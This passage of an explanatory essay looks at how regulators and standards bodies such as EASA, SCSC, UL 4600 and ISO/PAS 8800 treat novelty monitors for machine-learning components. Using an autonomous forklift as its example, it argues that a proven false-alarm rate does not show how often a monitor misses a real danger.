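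Another approach is to claim less at first. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues. A developer deploys vehicles in stages, and the failure-free record so far must support a prediction for a limited period ahead. By the simple rule above, 1,000 hours without a failure give a 95% chance of another 50 hours without one. The company could begin with one slow forklift in a fenced area and expand as its record grows. New kinds of danger could then appear while few people were exposed to them.

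### What assurance documents ask of a monitor

The most specific guidance on novelty monitors comes from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, in the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning. EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the conditions for which they designed the component. The system must be able to monitor whether inputs stay inside that domain, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". EASA considers this relatively easy for simple sensor readings. It says that a program trained to recognize out-of-distribution inputs "could be envisaged" for images and language.

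These objectives set no maximum miss rate for the monitor. Their alternative hypothesis is that an input is outside the domain, whether or not it is dangerous, and they do not list the kinds of out-of-domain input on which to test the monitor. When a safety assessment requires numbers, however, EASA asks for conservative estimates of how often a machine learning component fails. If an applicant's assessment counts an undetected out-of-domain input as a failure, the applicant will need to estimate a miss rate.

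EASA pays more attention to whether conditions in use match the assumptions. It wants developers to keep assessing safety after approval, for example by using recorded data to look for drift from the original domain. The recordings must also include the monitor's output, so an investigator could later examine inputs that raised no alarm. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning components that contain items at the two highest assurance levels for airborne systems. The concept paper is not yet binding. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) reports that in November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

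The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, publishes objectives for autonomous systems. The relevant one is "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." This requires more than detection because the system must cope with the input, but the objective specifies no rate. A developer could meet it with a monitor that triggers a safe stop, or with a system that handles the unfamiliar input correctly and needs no alarm.

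UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), known as UL 4600, requires autonomous vehicles to have a safety case built from explicit claims. The standard covers the validation of machine learning functions, and UL describes it as technology neutral, so it does not prescribe a particular kind of monitor. The forklift claim has the form such a safety case needs, and the developer would have to defend each part of the claim.

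ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build "a convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". A draft from August 2024 lists a clause on metrics, measurements and threshold design. A developer who justifies a threshold only by its false-alarm rate has not shown how often the detector will miss dangerous novelty.

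A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, summarized in Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production*, found no validated methods or agreed metrics for monitoring deployed AI systems.

### What a false-alarm guarantee is worth in a safety case

A safety case for the forklift has to show that the monitor detects dangers, that its alarms come early enough, that the forklift or a person then responds correctly, and that false alarms are rare enough for staff to keep responding. A conformal guarantee supports the last requirement. It is easy to obtain, its assumption is explicit, and the company can check it with fresh normal inputs.

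A precise number for one part may distract people from the others. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar dispute about software reliability. Some practitioners they respect regard demands for failure probabilities as "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion", because they think nobody can measure the effect of design faults. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that omits guidance on predicting reliability from development data, on the grounds that the available methods did not produce trustworthy results.

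Littlewood and Strigini disagree with the practitioners. They argue that an honest calculation sometimes shows little reason for confidence before deployment, and they call this "a benefit, not a defect" of using probabilities. They also reject the opposite conclusion, that regulators may ignore a required failure probability because nobody can demonstrate it. In their paraphrase of DO-178B, the aviation software standard of the time, a very low failure probability is required but impossible to prove, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They concede that some people called this paraphrase a caricature.

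The same substitution can happen with novelty monitors. A safety case needs a miss rate, but the developer has no dangerous examples from which to estimate one and can offer a proven false-alarm rate instead. Littlewood and Strigini's answer works here too, provided that the calculation includes the miss rate even when nobody has measured it. For any kind of danger on which it has no evidence, the company can enter a miss rate of 100%. The false-alarm guarantee then doesn't count as evidence of detection, and the company has to control those dangers in some other way, such as by limiting the forklift's speed or keeping people out of its aisles.
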